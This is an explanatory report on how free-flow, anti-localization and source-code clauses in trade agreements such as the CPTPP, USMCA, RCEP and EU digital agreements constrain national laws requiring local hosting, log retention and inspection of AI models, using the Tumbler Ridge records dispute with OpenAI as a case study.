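# Cross-Border Data Flow Commitments and National Oversight of AI Systems

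## What governments ask of AI providers and what they have promised in trade agreements

Cross-border data flow commitments are promises governments make to each other in trade agreements about where data may travel and where companies may keep it. The two main kinds are free-flow clauses and anti-localization clauses. In a free-flow clause, governments promise not to block or restrict the transfer of data across borders for business. In an anti-localization clause, they promise not to require companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. Some agreements add a source-code clause, in which governments promise not to demand access to a company's software source code, and sometimes its algorithms, before letting the company sell. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, finds that these rules have developed mainly outside the World Trade Organization, in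 preferential trade agreements and in newer agreements devoted to the digital economy.

The same governments now have to decide how to oversee AI models that foreign companies run on servers abroad. Some turn to data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data on servers inside the country. Maciel lists several aims for such measures, including privacy, auditing and law enforcement, cybersecurity, national security and support for domestic industry. Rules that help inspectors may also help local data-centre owners, which is one reason trading partners distrust them.

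### A request for records in British Columbia

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the Canadian province of British Columbia. The shooter had used ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. OpenAI had banned her account because of what she wrote there, and she had opened a second one. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province asked for the chat records, OpenAI refused, and the province sued in federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges, in a claim no court has yet tested, that OpenAI's own reviewers recommended a referral to the Canadian police and that the company's leadership overruled them.

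The provincial privacy regulator tried a second route, opening an investigation and ordering OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI challenged the order, according to a 27 October notice in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Newsroom*, and applied to the B.C. Supreme Court for judicial review (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In the American cases, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claims and keep the chat records sealed, and argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). By 5 December, almost ten months after the shooting, a California judge had ordered the release of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's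 ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

OpenAI had also told the California court that the families' claims belonged in British Columbia, partly because a court there could more easily compel local witnesses and records. This is legally consistent with resisting the regulator's order in British Columbia, since where a civil trial should be held and how far a privacy regulator's authority extends are separate questions. In practice, though, a government that wanted the records had to litigate in both places.

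Canadian authorities have asserted jurisdiction over foreign companies whose servers are outside Canada. *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), published in May 2026 by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, reports the results of an inquiry into how ChatGPT handles personal information. OpenAI had argued that the regulators could not examine what it did before it released ChatGPT in Canada on 30 November 2022, because it had no establishment or employees there. The regulators answered that the law requires a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, which a website can have without any physical presence. They pointed to OpenAI's Canadian users and subscribers, its use of Canadian data in training, and the constant flow of personal information between Canada and the United States. In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal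 had upheld a privacy order against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, on similar reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Beyond BC Court of Appeal upholds broad reach of provincial privacy laws*. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law scholar Scassa sees a pattern of large American companies contesting the Canadian commissioners' jurisdiction, and names Clearview and Facebook as earlier examples.

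A state can have legal authority over a foreign AI provider and still wait a long time for a document. Governments demand local servers, local records and inspection to try to get information from these providers faster.

### From the user to the data centre and back

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Training comes first and sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that encode statistical relationships between words and parts of words.

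Suppose someone in Vancouver types a question into a chatbot. The app sends this text, called the prompt, over an encrypted connection to one of the provider's entry points. Software there checks the account and its usage limits, then chooses a data centre with spare capacity. Chips in that data centre already hold a copy of the model's weights in memory. They convert the prompt into tokens (numerical codes for words or fragments of words) and compute the reply, called the output, one token at a time. Filters may screen both the prompt and the output for prohibited content. The output then travels back to Vancouver, usually within seconds.

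The provider usually stores a user's conversation with a model so that the user can return to it. It also writes a log, which may include the account, the time, the network address, the model version and any filter warnings. If a warning leads to human review, the provider may also record what the reviewers saw and decided. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI used a subset of users' interactions to refine its models. Answering a question does not change the model's weights, and the user never receives them.

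None of this has to happen in one country. A company can copy the weights to any data centre with suitable chips, for reasons such as cheaper power, shorter distances to users and spare capacity at busy hours. It can keep the logs somewhere else. Many requests arrive through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other businesses build a provider's model into their own products. A Canadian clinic's booking assistant might run on a software firm's servers in one country and call a model in another, with each company keeping its own log.

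Spreading a service across several sites also makes it more resilient. In March 2026 drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia, and airports, a stock market and many businesses stopped working, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. A law that confines a country's users to domestic servers reduces that resilience, unless the country is large enough to hold several independent sites.

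### The sample law and what each article is for

The sample law is an invented statute that states the three demands as a legislature might write them. It applies to advanced models, meaning general-purpose AI models above a capability threshold that the regulator sets.

- Article 1. A provider may serve an advanced model to users in the country only from servers in the country.
- Article 2. A provider of an advanced model must keep its logs and incident records in the country.
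- Article 3. A provider must open the infrastructure on which it runs an advanced model to the regulator's inspectors.

Statutes usually measure an AI model's capability by a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and a 2025 California statute sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

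Article 1 requires providers to run inference for local users on servers inside the regulating state's territory. The regulator hopes to gain firmer jurisdiction and the ability to stop a system. After the Canadian decisions, the gain in jurisdiction looks modest, because a state may be able to claim jurisdiction without any servers on its territory. The ability to stop a system is a more substantial gain, because officers can enter a local data centre, whereas a company can ignore an order to shut down a service abroad until a foreign court enforces it. But shutting down a local server achieves little if the same model can still serve local users from abroad, so Article 1 has to forbid service from anywhere else. That prohibition makes local computing facilities a condition of doing business, which is what an anti-localization clause addresses.

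Foreign law can also apply to data hosted locally. Harvey (2026) made this point in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, two days after his office, the British Columbia privacy regulator, announced OpenAI's challenge. Harvey said that five years ago, people who discussed data sovereignty mostly asked where the servers were. Then they asked where data went in transit, and later what foreign laws applied to it. His example was the US CLOUD Act, under which US legal process can reach data on Canadian servers if the company that holds it falls under US jurisdiction.

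Article 2 is about evidence, and the Tumbler Ridge dispute shows both its appeal and its weakness. The province wanted the conversations, but its negligence claim depends at least as much on OpenAI's internal review and its decision not to call the police. Article 2 therefore covers incident records as well as chat logs. Storing records locally, however, does not guarantee access to them. The province's complaint was that OpenAI refused to hand records over, and if OpenAI had kept a copy on a server in Vancouver but still controlled access to it, much the same dispute could have followed in a local court. Article 2 needs a power of access to be worth much. But once a regulator has a reliable power of access, it has to explain why the records must also be local, and trade partners will press that question hard. The verb "keep" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the only copy must stay in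 the country, or that the provider may store and process the originals abroad as long as it leaves a copy at home.

The purpose of Article 3 is verification. In the joint investigation, the Canadian regulators relied on OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its employees, public sources, and their own tests of ChatGPT, which they ran as ordinary users would. They did not list any examination of the servers or the weights among their sources. Outside testers can learn how a chatbot responds on a given day, but they cannot easily establish which version of the model is running, whether the filters work as the company described, or whether the logs are complete. The investigation lasted from May 2023 to May 2026 and covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had by then followed with several newer generations. Inspection might have shortened it, though legal argument and the number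 of issues the four offices took on surely caused part of the delay. The scope of Article 3 depends on what "infrastructure" includes. If inspectors may read the software as well as check the machines, the source-code clause becomes relevant.

### What a trade commitment binds a state to do

A trade commitment binds the governments that signed the treaty and places no duty on OpenAI or its users. The company appears in the treaty only as a covered person, meaning a company or investor of a treaty partner that the clause protects. Canada, for instance, accepted free-flow, anti-localization and source-code clauses in two agreements it signed in 2018, one with the United States and Mexico and the other the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a pact among eleven Pacific countries. If Canada enacted the sample law, the United States could complain about the treatment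 of American AI companies. Canada's national government would normally have to answer the complaint, even if a province had passed the law.

If the partner government wins such a dispute, the remedy is usually prospective. The losing state should amend or withdraw the measure, or agree on compensation. If it does neither, the partner may retaliate by suspending some of its own commitments, for example by raising tariffs on goods unrelated to AI. Some agreements also allow foreign investors to claim damages before an arbitral tribunal. Otherwise, covered persons have to persuade their own government to act.

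A breach of a trade agreement does not by itself void the domestic law. A trade panel cannot strike down a statute, and domestic courts keep applying it until the legislature changes it. Courts in some countries can apply certain treaties directly, but modern trade agreements often exclude this. An American provider would therefore have to obey the sample law or leave the market, even while the US government pursued a strong case against it.

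A trade commitment therefore deters governments from passing certain laws. How strongly it does so depends on who complains and how much trade they can threaten, so a small exporting country that depends on one large market has much more to fear than the European Union does. Much of the effect probably comes before any dispute, when trade officials warn legislators that a draft would breach an agreement and the legislators soften it. Such cases leave little public trace. Harvey, who argued for stronger control over Canadian data, accepted that states "are bound by agreed-upon rules" and that absolute data sovereignty is unrealistic.

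### How far states have got in regulating general-purpose models

Most governments that might want something like the sample law have no leading AI developer at home. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the European Union and nineteen national jurisdictions in this position, including Canada, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, which they call AI middle-powers. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, up to 30 July 2026, and sorted the provisions into four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting.

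Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules or plans in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas. Evaluation, the area closest to Article 3, had particularly few binding rules. Of its 136 provisions, six were binding, and ninety allowed or required companies to assess themselves. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But their detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as applying to model developers, so it is safer to say that one or two jurisdictions impose such a duty.

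Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most active, tests the models that companies choose to submit. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions required anyone to send the results to a named authority.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping has a European tilt. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also coded legal texts but not practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding provisions probably understates the pressure on providers in Japan. The four areas did not include the location of servers and records, so the figures do not show how many states already require local hosting.

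*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also found weaknesses in incident reporting. It assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information up to the end of August, and fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Schwab and colleagues contrast their findings with the view of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers cannot constrain the development of frontier models and should concentrate on how companies deploy them. The sample law takes roughly this approach. It does not regulate training, only the service provided to local users, which a middle power can regulate. Trade commitments also apply most directly to this service, because the provider is selling it across a border and data has to cross that border with every request.

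As of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had found Canadian provisions in the first three areas but no rule requiring AI providers to report serious incidents, wherever they kept their records. They looked only for rules aimed at general-purpose AI and for duties that begin once serious harm has occurred, so their result does not show what other Canadian law may have required of OpenAI before the shooting.

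## How free-flow and anti-localization clauses are written

Whether the sample law breaches a trade agreement depends on the agreement's wording, which varies. Most current clauses descend from two models. One comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States helped draft but left in 2017. The remaining countries kept the data clauses in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which the United Kingdom joined in 2024. The United States, Mexico and Canada tightened the same clauses in their 2018 agreement, the USMCA. The European Union wrote the other model and has used it in agreements with the UK and Singapore. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a pact among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries including China and Japan, repeats much of the CPTPP's wording but removes most of its force.

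### Who the clauses protect

*Digital Trade* (2023), the US International Trade Administration's copy of USMCA chapter 19, defines a covered person as an investor of a member country, an investment that such an investor has made in another member country, or a service supplier of a member country. The CPTPP's definition is almost the same. An American AI company that serves Canadians from California is covered as a service supplier. If it opens a Canadian subsidiary, the subsidiary is covered as an investment, so the company does not lose protection by setting up locally.

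Companies from countries outside the agreement have no such protection. Canada could require a Chinese developer to host its model in Canada without breaching the USMCA or the CPTPP, unless the developer sold through a subsidiary in a member country. A purely domestic developer gets no practical help either, because other governments have little reason to complain on its behalf.

The free-flow clause protects a transfer of information when the transfer is "for the conduct of the business of a covered person", regardless of whose information it is or where that person lives. When someone in Vancouver sends a prompt to a chatbot in the United States, the transfer is part of the American provider's business. A Canadian clinic whose booking assistant calls a foreign model is a slightly harder case, since the transfer also serves the clinic and its software supplier, but the clause probably still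 applies because the transfer is part of the foreign provider's business too.

The EU's agreements differ on whether they limit protection to covered persons. The digital title of the EU–UK trade agreement, which appears in Travers Smith's *Digital Trade*, has no such limit and bars certain restrictions on data flows "between the Parties". The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore protects only individuals and enterprises of the two sides. An enterprise must have substantive business operations in the EU or Singapore, so a foreign AI company could not gain protection by registering a shell company there.

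### "Allow", "restrict" and "prevent"

The three data-flow articles in the Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) differ mainly in their verbs. CPTPP members "shall allow" data transfers for business. The United States and Japan promised in their bilateral digital agreement not to "prohibit or restrict" them, the same wording as USMCA Article 19.11. RCEP members "shall not prevent" them.

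"Prevent" is the weakest of these. If a regulator lets data leave the country after a security review that companies can realistically pass, the review delays the transfer and makes it more expensive but does not prevent it.

The difference between "allow" and "restrict" is less clear. Testimony to the US International Trade Commission, published by Brookings, called the USMCA wording an improvement because it implies that free flow is the norm. The practical difference may be small, though. The CPTPP's public policy exception covers measures inconsistent with the duty to allow transfers, and it forbids those measures from imposing "restrictions on transfers of information greater than are required", so the drafters seem to have assumed that a restriction short of a ban could already breach that duty. However, the CPTPP article opens by recognising that each member may have its own regulatory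 requirements for data transfers, which a panel might read as tolerance for ordinary conditions. The USMCA dropped that paragraph.

The best guide to the word "restrict" is *China – Raw Materials* (2012), a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute in which the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged Chinese limits on exports of materials such as bauxite and coke. WTO rules on trade in goods bar export "prohibitions or restrictions" other than duties and similar charges. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, cited a dictionary definition of a restriction as "a limiting condition or regulation" and concluded that the word refers generally to something with a limiting effect. On this reading, a government can restrict trade without stopping it.

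USMCA Article 19.11 also puts "restrict" next to "prohibit", and the word would be redundant if it covered only bans. On this reading, a rule that companies may send prompts abroad only with the regulator's approval is a restriction even if the regulator usually approves. A rule that they must first sign a particular contract with the recipient or get each user's consent is probably one too. The USMCA's article on personal information, under which "any restrictions on cross-border flows" of such information should be necessary and proportionate, supports this reading. The drafters probably had the transfer rules of privacy laws in mind, and most of those rules set conditions on transfers rather than banning them.

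Not every formality is a restriction, however. The complaining government would have to show a limiting effect, and a duty to note each transfer in a register would probably have none. The raw materials case also does not bind a USMCA panel, because it concerned goods under a different treaty. IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* points out that nobody has yet litigated how obligations of this kind apply to domestic digital regulation. Still, a panel would need a reason to read such an ordinary word more narrowly, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

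Article 1 of the sample law breaches the free-flow clause whichever of the three verbs the clause uses. A provider that may serve local users only from local servers cannot send their prompts to a foreign data centre for inference. It could still copy the conversations abroad afterwards, but that would not help it answer the user. Article 2 breaches the clause if "keep" means that the only copy of the logs must stay in the country. If keeping a mirrored copy in the country is enough, the clause hardly restricts it.

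### Local servers as a condition of doing business

A requirement to keep a mirrored copy of data in the country conflicts with the anti-localization clause rather than the free-flow clause. USMCA Article 19.12, CPTPP Article 14.13 and RCEP Article 12.14 all bar a member from requiring a covered person to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory "as a condition for conducting business in that territory".

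"Use or locate" covers both rented and owned equipment, so a government cannot avoid the clause by letting a foreign AI company lease space from a local cloud firm instead of building its own facilities.

The definition of computing facilities includes storage devices as well as servers. Even the mildest form of Article 2 needs a disk in the country to hold the copy, so it falls within the clause. The definition only covers equipment that processes or stores information "for commercial use", and a government might argue that a disk holding only compliance records has no commercial use. That argument looks weak, because the provider would be running the disk as part of a commercial service.

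The words "as a condition" clearly cover a licence available only to companies with local servers. They should also cover a general legal duty to host locally, backed by fines, since a company that ignores the duty cannot do business lawfully. They do not cover inducements, so the clause does not stop a government from offering tax credits, cheap electricity or quicker safety reviews to providers that host locally.

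A harder case is a law that gives the provider a choice, for example between keeping logs in the country and guaranteeing the regulator access to them abroad. Such a law does not require local facilities if companies can realistically choose the second option, but a panel would probably find that it does if the access conditions are too demanding for anyone to meet.

The three agreements differ on exceptions. The Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, a Chinese government copy of the CPTPP chapter, contains a public policy exception for both the free-flow clause and the anti-localization clause. The USMCA has one only for the free-flow clause. Its anti-localization clause, Article 19.12, is a single sentence with no exception, so only the narrower exceptions that apply to the whole agreement are available. Canada, a party to both the CPTPP and the USMCA, could defend an in-country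 hosting rule against Japan on public policy grounds, but it would need a different and more difficult defence against the United States, where most of the companies are.

ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) found no legally effective change to these USMCA rules as of 18 October 2026. The agreement is under joint review, though, and comments are due to the US Trade Representative on 12 January 2027.

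### The European list

The EU does not begin with a broad ban. Its model clause commits both sides to cross-border data flows and then lists the specific kinds of measure that they may not use to restrict them. The agreement with the UK lists four:

- requiring the use of computing facilities or network elements in the country for processing, including facilities that the country must certify or approve
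- requiring companies to store or process data in the country
- prohibiting storage or processing in the partner's territory
- allowing transfers only if the company uses local facilities or localizes data

The agreement with Singapore adds a fifth, a ban on bringing data into the country. The agreement entered into force on 1 February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*.

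The list is closed, so the clause does not bar a restriction that is not on it, even a burdensome one. This suits the EU because its privacy law allows personal data to be transferred only to countries with adequate protection or under safeguards such as standard contracts. Under the USMCA's wording, those rules would probably count as restrictions that the EU would have to defend as necessary, which it does not have to do under its own wording. Either side may propose additions to the list, and the other has promised to give the request "sympathetic consideration".

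The EU added a second protection for the same law. Both agreements let a party protect personal data, including by rules on transfers, as long as its law provides instruments that allow transfers "under conditions of general application". The Singapore text is slightly broader and covers any measures a party "deems appropriate". People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, but a government could not use these provisions to defend Article 1 of the sample law as a privacy measure, because the article offers no instrument by which a provider could lawfully process a local user's prompt abroad.

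Article 1 is also clearly on the list. Article 3 could be too, if the regulator let providers run models only on infrastructure its inspectors had approved, because the first item names certified and approved facilities. The treatment of mirrored copies is less certain. A rule that logs may leave only after the provider has stored a copy at home makes the transfer contingent on localization, which is the fourth item. A rule that requires a copy but sets no condition on the transfer is easier to defend, because the list describes ways of restricting data flows and this rule arguably doesn't restrict them. The complaining side would answer that the rule requires storage in the country, which is the second item. The Pacific agreements are clearer on this point, since their anti-localization clause applies whether or not a rule affects data flows.

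Both EU agreements also reaffirm each side's right to regulate. IELP Blog's *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024) questions whether such provisions have much impact. The wording supports this view because it reaffirms a right without exempting any measure. A government defending an AI law would do better to rely on the Singapore agreement's public policy exception, which explicitly mentions safe and trustworthy AI.

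### RCEP's self-judging version

RCEP's clauses are firmly worded but have broad exceptions. DFAT's *Electronic Commerce*, the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the chapter, allows any measure that a member "considers necessary" for a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote confirms that the member decides what is necessary. Other members may not dispute measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. The chapter is also outside RCEP's dispute settlement system, at least until the members review that exclusion, so a disagreement can go no further than consultations and a joint committee.

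James Bacchus, a former member of the WTO's Appellate Body, concludes in *The Digital Decide* that localization rules are in effect self-judging under RCEP. He suspects Chinese influence and hopes that a WTO agreement will not copy the approach. The text does set one objective limit, that a public policy measure may not be arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, but this has little effect because no panel can apply it. Viet Nam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar do not have to apply the clauses for the first five years, which end at the start of 2027, and all but Viet Nam may take up to three more years if they need them.

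| Agreement | Transfers of data | Local facilities | Exceptions in the data articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Members "shall allow" them | Not as a condition of business | Public policy, for both clauses |
| USMCA | Members may not "prohibit or restrict" them | Not as a condition of business | Public policy, for transfers only |
| EU–UK | No restriction by four listed means | On the list | Personal data safeguard |
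| EU–Singapore | No restriction by five listed means | On the list | Personal data safeguard and public policy |
| RCEP | Members "shall not prevent" them | Not as a condition of business | Public policy and security, with necessity left to the member |

### What the chapters leave out

The CPTPP, USMCA and RCEP chapters do not apply to government procurement, so a tax office buying an AI service can require the supplier to run the model in the country. This exclusion gives governments considerable room because they are large customers, but it does not cover purchases by banks, private clinics or ordinary users.

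The chapters also exclude information "held or processed by or on behalf of" a government, along with measures related to that information, "including measures related to its collection". Because "on behalf of" covers contractors, a company that runs a chatbot for a ministry can be required to store the ministry's data locally.

The reference to collection could matter a good deal for Article 2. If the law told providers to send the regulator a copy of each incident record, instead of telling them to store the records in the country, the regulator would hold the copy and the duty to send it would be a measure related to its collection. The digital trade chapter would then arguably not apply. This looks like a much safer way to draft the law for incident reports, but a government could not declare that a company holds all its chat logs on the state's behalf, because the company keeps them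 for its own purposes and trading partners would see this as evasion. The EU–Singapore agreement has a similar exclusion, and a footnote extends it to the systems and facilities that handle government information. The EU–UK digital title excludes only audio-visual services, so a government there has to look elsewhere in the agreement for an exception.

The CPTPP, the USMCA and RCEP exclude financial institutions from their definitions of a covered person. Article 17.18 of the USMCA covers these institutions separately and limits local storage requirements when regulators have access to the records. An AI company does not become a financial institution because banks use its model.

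CPTPP members attached lists of measures that do not conform to the agreement's services and investment chapters, and the free-flow and anti-localization clauses also do not apply to the listed aspects of those measures. Some entries reserve the right to adopt new rules in a whole sector. If two members passed identical AI laws, only one might be in breach, because the other had reserved the sector. RCEP works similarly. The USMCA's digital chapter also refers to the services and investment exceptions, but no paragraph in it exempts listed measures from the data clauses.

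### States that signed no digital chapter

A government that has never signed a digital trade chapter may still have made promises that affect data flows. Every WTO member is bound by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which dates from 1994 and contains no anti-localization clause. Its main duties apply only to the sectors each member listed in its schedule of commitments, and only to the ways of supplying those services that the member opened. Many members listed computer services, including data processing, and many opened them to supply from abroad.

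If a member made that commitment in full, Article 1 of the sample law is open to challenge under two rules. The market access rule forbids limits on the number of suppliers or the volume of service, and a law that allows no supply from abroad sets the limit at zero. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body applied this reasoning to an American ban on remote betting. The national treatment rule forbids a member to treat foreign services or suppliers less favourably than similar domestic ones, and even identical rules can breach it if they change the conditions of competition in favour of domestic companies. A local-server rule makes a foreign provider pay for a new data centre and may cost a domestic provider nothing. The defending government would cite a footnote under which members need not compensate for disadvantages that come from a supplier's being foreign. But the law itself creates the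 cost here, so the footnote should not help much.

The GATS annex on telecommunications contains the nearest thing to a free-flow clause. For services in its schedule, a member must let foreign suppliers use public networks to move information "within and across borders", though it may still protect the security and confidentiality of messages.

AI services are hard to classify under the GATS because its schedules rest on a 1991 list of sectors that was not written with general-purpose models in mind. A provider would say that it sells data processing. A government might answer that a model which gives medical or legal advice supplies medical or legal services, for which the government promised much less. The EU and the UK have tried to draw this line for trade between them. They count data processing, storage and hosting as computer services, but do not count a service as one merely because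 computers make it possible. Under that rule, the classification could change with what the user asks, which makes the GATS a less predictable constraint than a digital trade chapter.

### The WTO text without data clauses

A large group of WTO members began negotiating rules on electronic commerce in 2019. The talks covered data flows and localization from early on, and Bacchus describes a draft with two alternative provisions on the location of computing facilities. The United States had been the leading advocate of strong rules, but in October 2023 it withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows, localization and source code, saying it wanted to leave room for Congress to regulate large technology companies. The USMCA and the agreement with Japan remained binding.

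The text that the negotiators published in July 2024 has no free-flow, anti-localization or source-code clause. It covers less contentious subjects such as electronic signatures, paperless trade, customs duties on electronic transmissions and consumer protection. The United States did not join it. Article 35 allows for further negotiations.

The supporters then asked the WTO's General Council to adopt a draft decision adding the text, the *Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, to the organization's rulebook. The WTO's founding agreement requires consensus for such an addition, so a single member can block it, and India and South Africa objected. Neither outcome would affect the sample law, because the text contains nothing the law could breach.

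### One-way duties in the new American agreements

Under the second Trump administration, the United States returned to data-flow commitments in a different form, the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), which place most digital duties on the partner and few or none on the United States. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), an overview by the American technology industry association CCIA, quotes the digital provisions of ten concluded ARTs, with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Bangladesh, Jordan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala.

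Eight of the ten, all except Argentina's and Bangladesh's, commit the partner to ensuring that data can be transferred "across trusted borders" for business. The Indonesian and Malaysian versions add that the data should be appropriately protected. Argentina instead promises to recognise the United States as a country with adequate protection for personal data, and Bangladesh promises to accept two international privacy certification schemes as a legal basis for transfers.

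The clause does not specify which borders are trusted. The United States will presumably regard its own as trusted. A partner could argue that trust depends on its assessment of the recipient country's laws, and could cite the CLOUD Act, which Harvey raised in Vancouver, in support. In an ordinary trade agreement, a panel would eventually settle the meaning. Under the ARTs, a party that believes the other has breached the agreement can act under its own law after seeking consultations, so the American reading is likely to prevail whenever the United States is willing to threaten tariffs.

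CCIA counts three ARTs that address localization, but only Indonesia's resembles an anti-localization clause. Indonesia must refrain from requiring companies to process data onshore, "particularly in the financial space", provided that its authorities keep access to data held abroad. It also may not restrict American insurers from storing data elsewhere. El Salvador's commitments concern cloud storage of credit histories and the acceptance of American cloud certifications in government purchasing, and Guatemala's concern only government purchasing. Neither country's commitments would stop it from requiring private AI companies to use local servers. In those countries, the argument against Article 1 would have to rely on the promise to let data cross trusted borders. That promise should be enough, since prompts have to leave the country for a foreign server to answer them, but it would be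 a weak basis for challenging a requirement to keep a mirrored copy in the country.

All ten agreements also forbid discrimination against American digital products, and all but Bangladesh's extend this to digital services. IELP Blog raises the questions of whether "discriminate" refers to a law's intent or its effect, and whether legitimate regulatory aims count. The sample law's threshold applies to every advanced model regardless of origin, but in a country with no leading developer of its own, the companies above the threshold would mostly be American. The law would therefore probably pass a test of intent but might fail a test of effect, especially if local companies with smaller models competed for the same customers. Malaysia obtained a footnote confirming its right to regulate in the public interest, though IELP Blog suggests it may not be worth much.

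Several partners also accepted limits on the digital agreements they may sign with other countries. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult the United States, and Indonesia must communicate with it, before entering a digital agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The agreements with Guatemala, Bangladesh, Taiwan and Jordan let the United States terminate them in some such cases. According to IELP Blog, this is mainly an attempt to keep out rules with connections to China. These limits could also discourage a partner from joining a regional agreement with more generous exceptions for AI oversight.

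CCIA describes the concluded ARTs as binding, in contrast to the looser frameworks that the United States has announced with the EU, India, South Korea and the UK. But each ART enters into force only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. Cambodia's takes effect on the date of the last notification, and Indonesia's 90 days later. Until then, the ART does not oblige the partner to let data cross trusted borders, although few governments would pass a local hosting law in the meantime.

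## The exceptions a government can invoke

A government can keep a law that breaches a data clause if an exception in the treaty covers it. Suppose Canada enacted the sample law, and Japan complained under the CPTPP and the United States under the USMCA. Canada could rely on the public policy exception in the data articles, the general exceptions that both agreements borrow from the GATS, or the security exception. The complaining government would have to prove the breach, and Canada would then have to show that its law met the conditions of the exception it chose.

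### The public policy exception

A CPTPP member may depart from the free-flow clause or the anti-localization clause to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, on two conditions. The member may not apply the measure as a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade, and the measure may not restrict transfers, or the location of computing facilities, more than the objective requires. The USMCA sets almost the same conditions for transfers.

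A panel would probably first consider whether the law's objective is legitimate. Neither agreement lists legitimate objectives, and trade tribunals seldom reject an aim that a government states in good faith. Preventing chatbots from helping people plan violence would surely qualify. Citing only "AI safety" would help Canada less, because a panel has to know which harm a law should prevent, and how much of it, before it can judge whether the law goes too far. The EU–Singapore agreement's reference to safe and trustworthy AI therefore establishes only that the objective is legitimate, which is the easiest part of the defence.

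The panel would then look for discrimination. The sample law treats all advanced models alike, but legislatures rarely pass a bill unchanged. They might exempt university spin-offs, give domestic companies two extra years to comply, or set the capability threshold just above the largest domestic model. Canada would need a safety-related reason for each change. The panel might also find a disguised restriction if ministers had promoted the bill as a way to attract data-centre investment.

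A measure must then pass the necessity test, which it fails if it restricts trade more than its aim requires. Panels decide this mostly by comparing the measure with less restrictive alternatives. This is the hardest condition for Article 1 to meet, since it forbids all service from abroad. A version of Article 2 that requires only a mirrored copy is much more likely to pass.

Under a footnote to the USMCA's exception, a measure also fails if it treats data transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and so puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Article 1 would let a provider send a Vancouver user's prompt to a server in Toronto but not to one in Seattle. Canada could reply that it cares whether inspectors can reach the server, and that the border is only a proxy for this. But that reply is weak, because a provider that offered inspectors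 full access in Seattle would still be breaking the law.

### The general exceptions

The CPTPP and the USMCA both apply three paragraphs of GATS Article XIV to their digital chapters. These exceptions matter most to Canada in a dispute with the United States, because the USMCA's anti-localization clause has no public policy exception. Other governments should check whether their own agreements include them, because according to IISD's *Environmental Exceptions*, most modern regional agreements repeat or incorporate the general exceptions for trade in goods, but fewer do so for services.

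Paragraph (a) covers measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and a footnote limits the public order ground to cases of "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect life or health. Paragraph (c) covers measures necessary to secure compliance with other laws, including those on fraud, personal privacy and safety, provided that those laws do not breach the agreement.

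Canada would have to justify each article of the sample law under an exception on this closed list. A shooting that a chatbot company might have helped to prevent could plausibly support the exception for life and health, and perhaps the one for public order. Paragraph (c) looks more promising for Article 2. If Canada first required AI companies to report credible threats of violence, it could defend the duty to keep logs as a way to enforce that requirement. Without such a law, Canada could not argue that keeping logs secures compliance with it.

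A measure that fits one of the article's paragraphs must also satisfy the article's opening words, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. The chapeau repeats the ban on arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

### How the necessity test worked in *US – Gambling*

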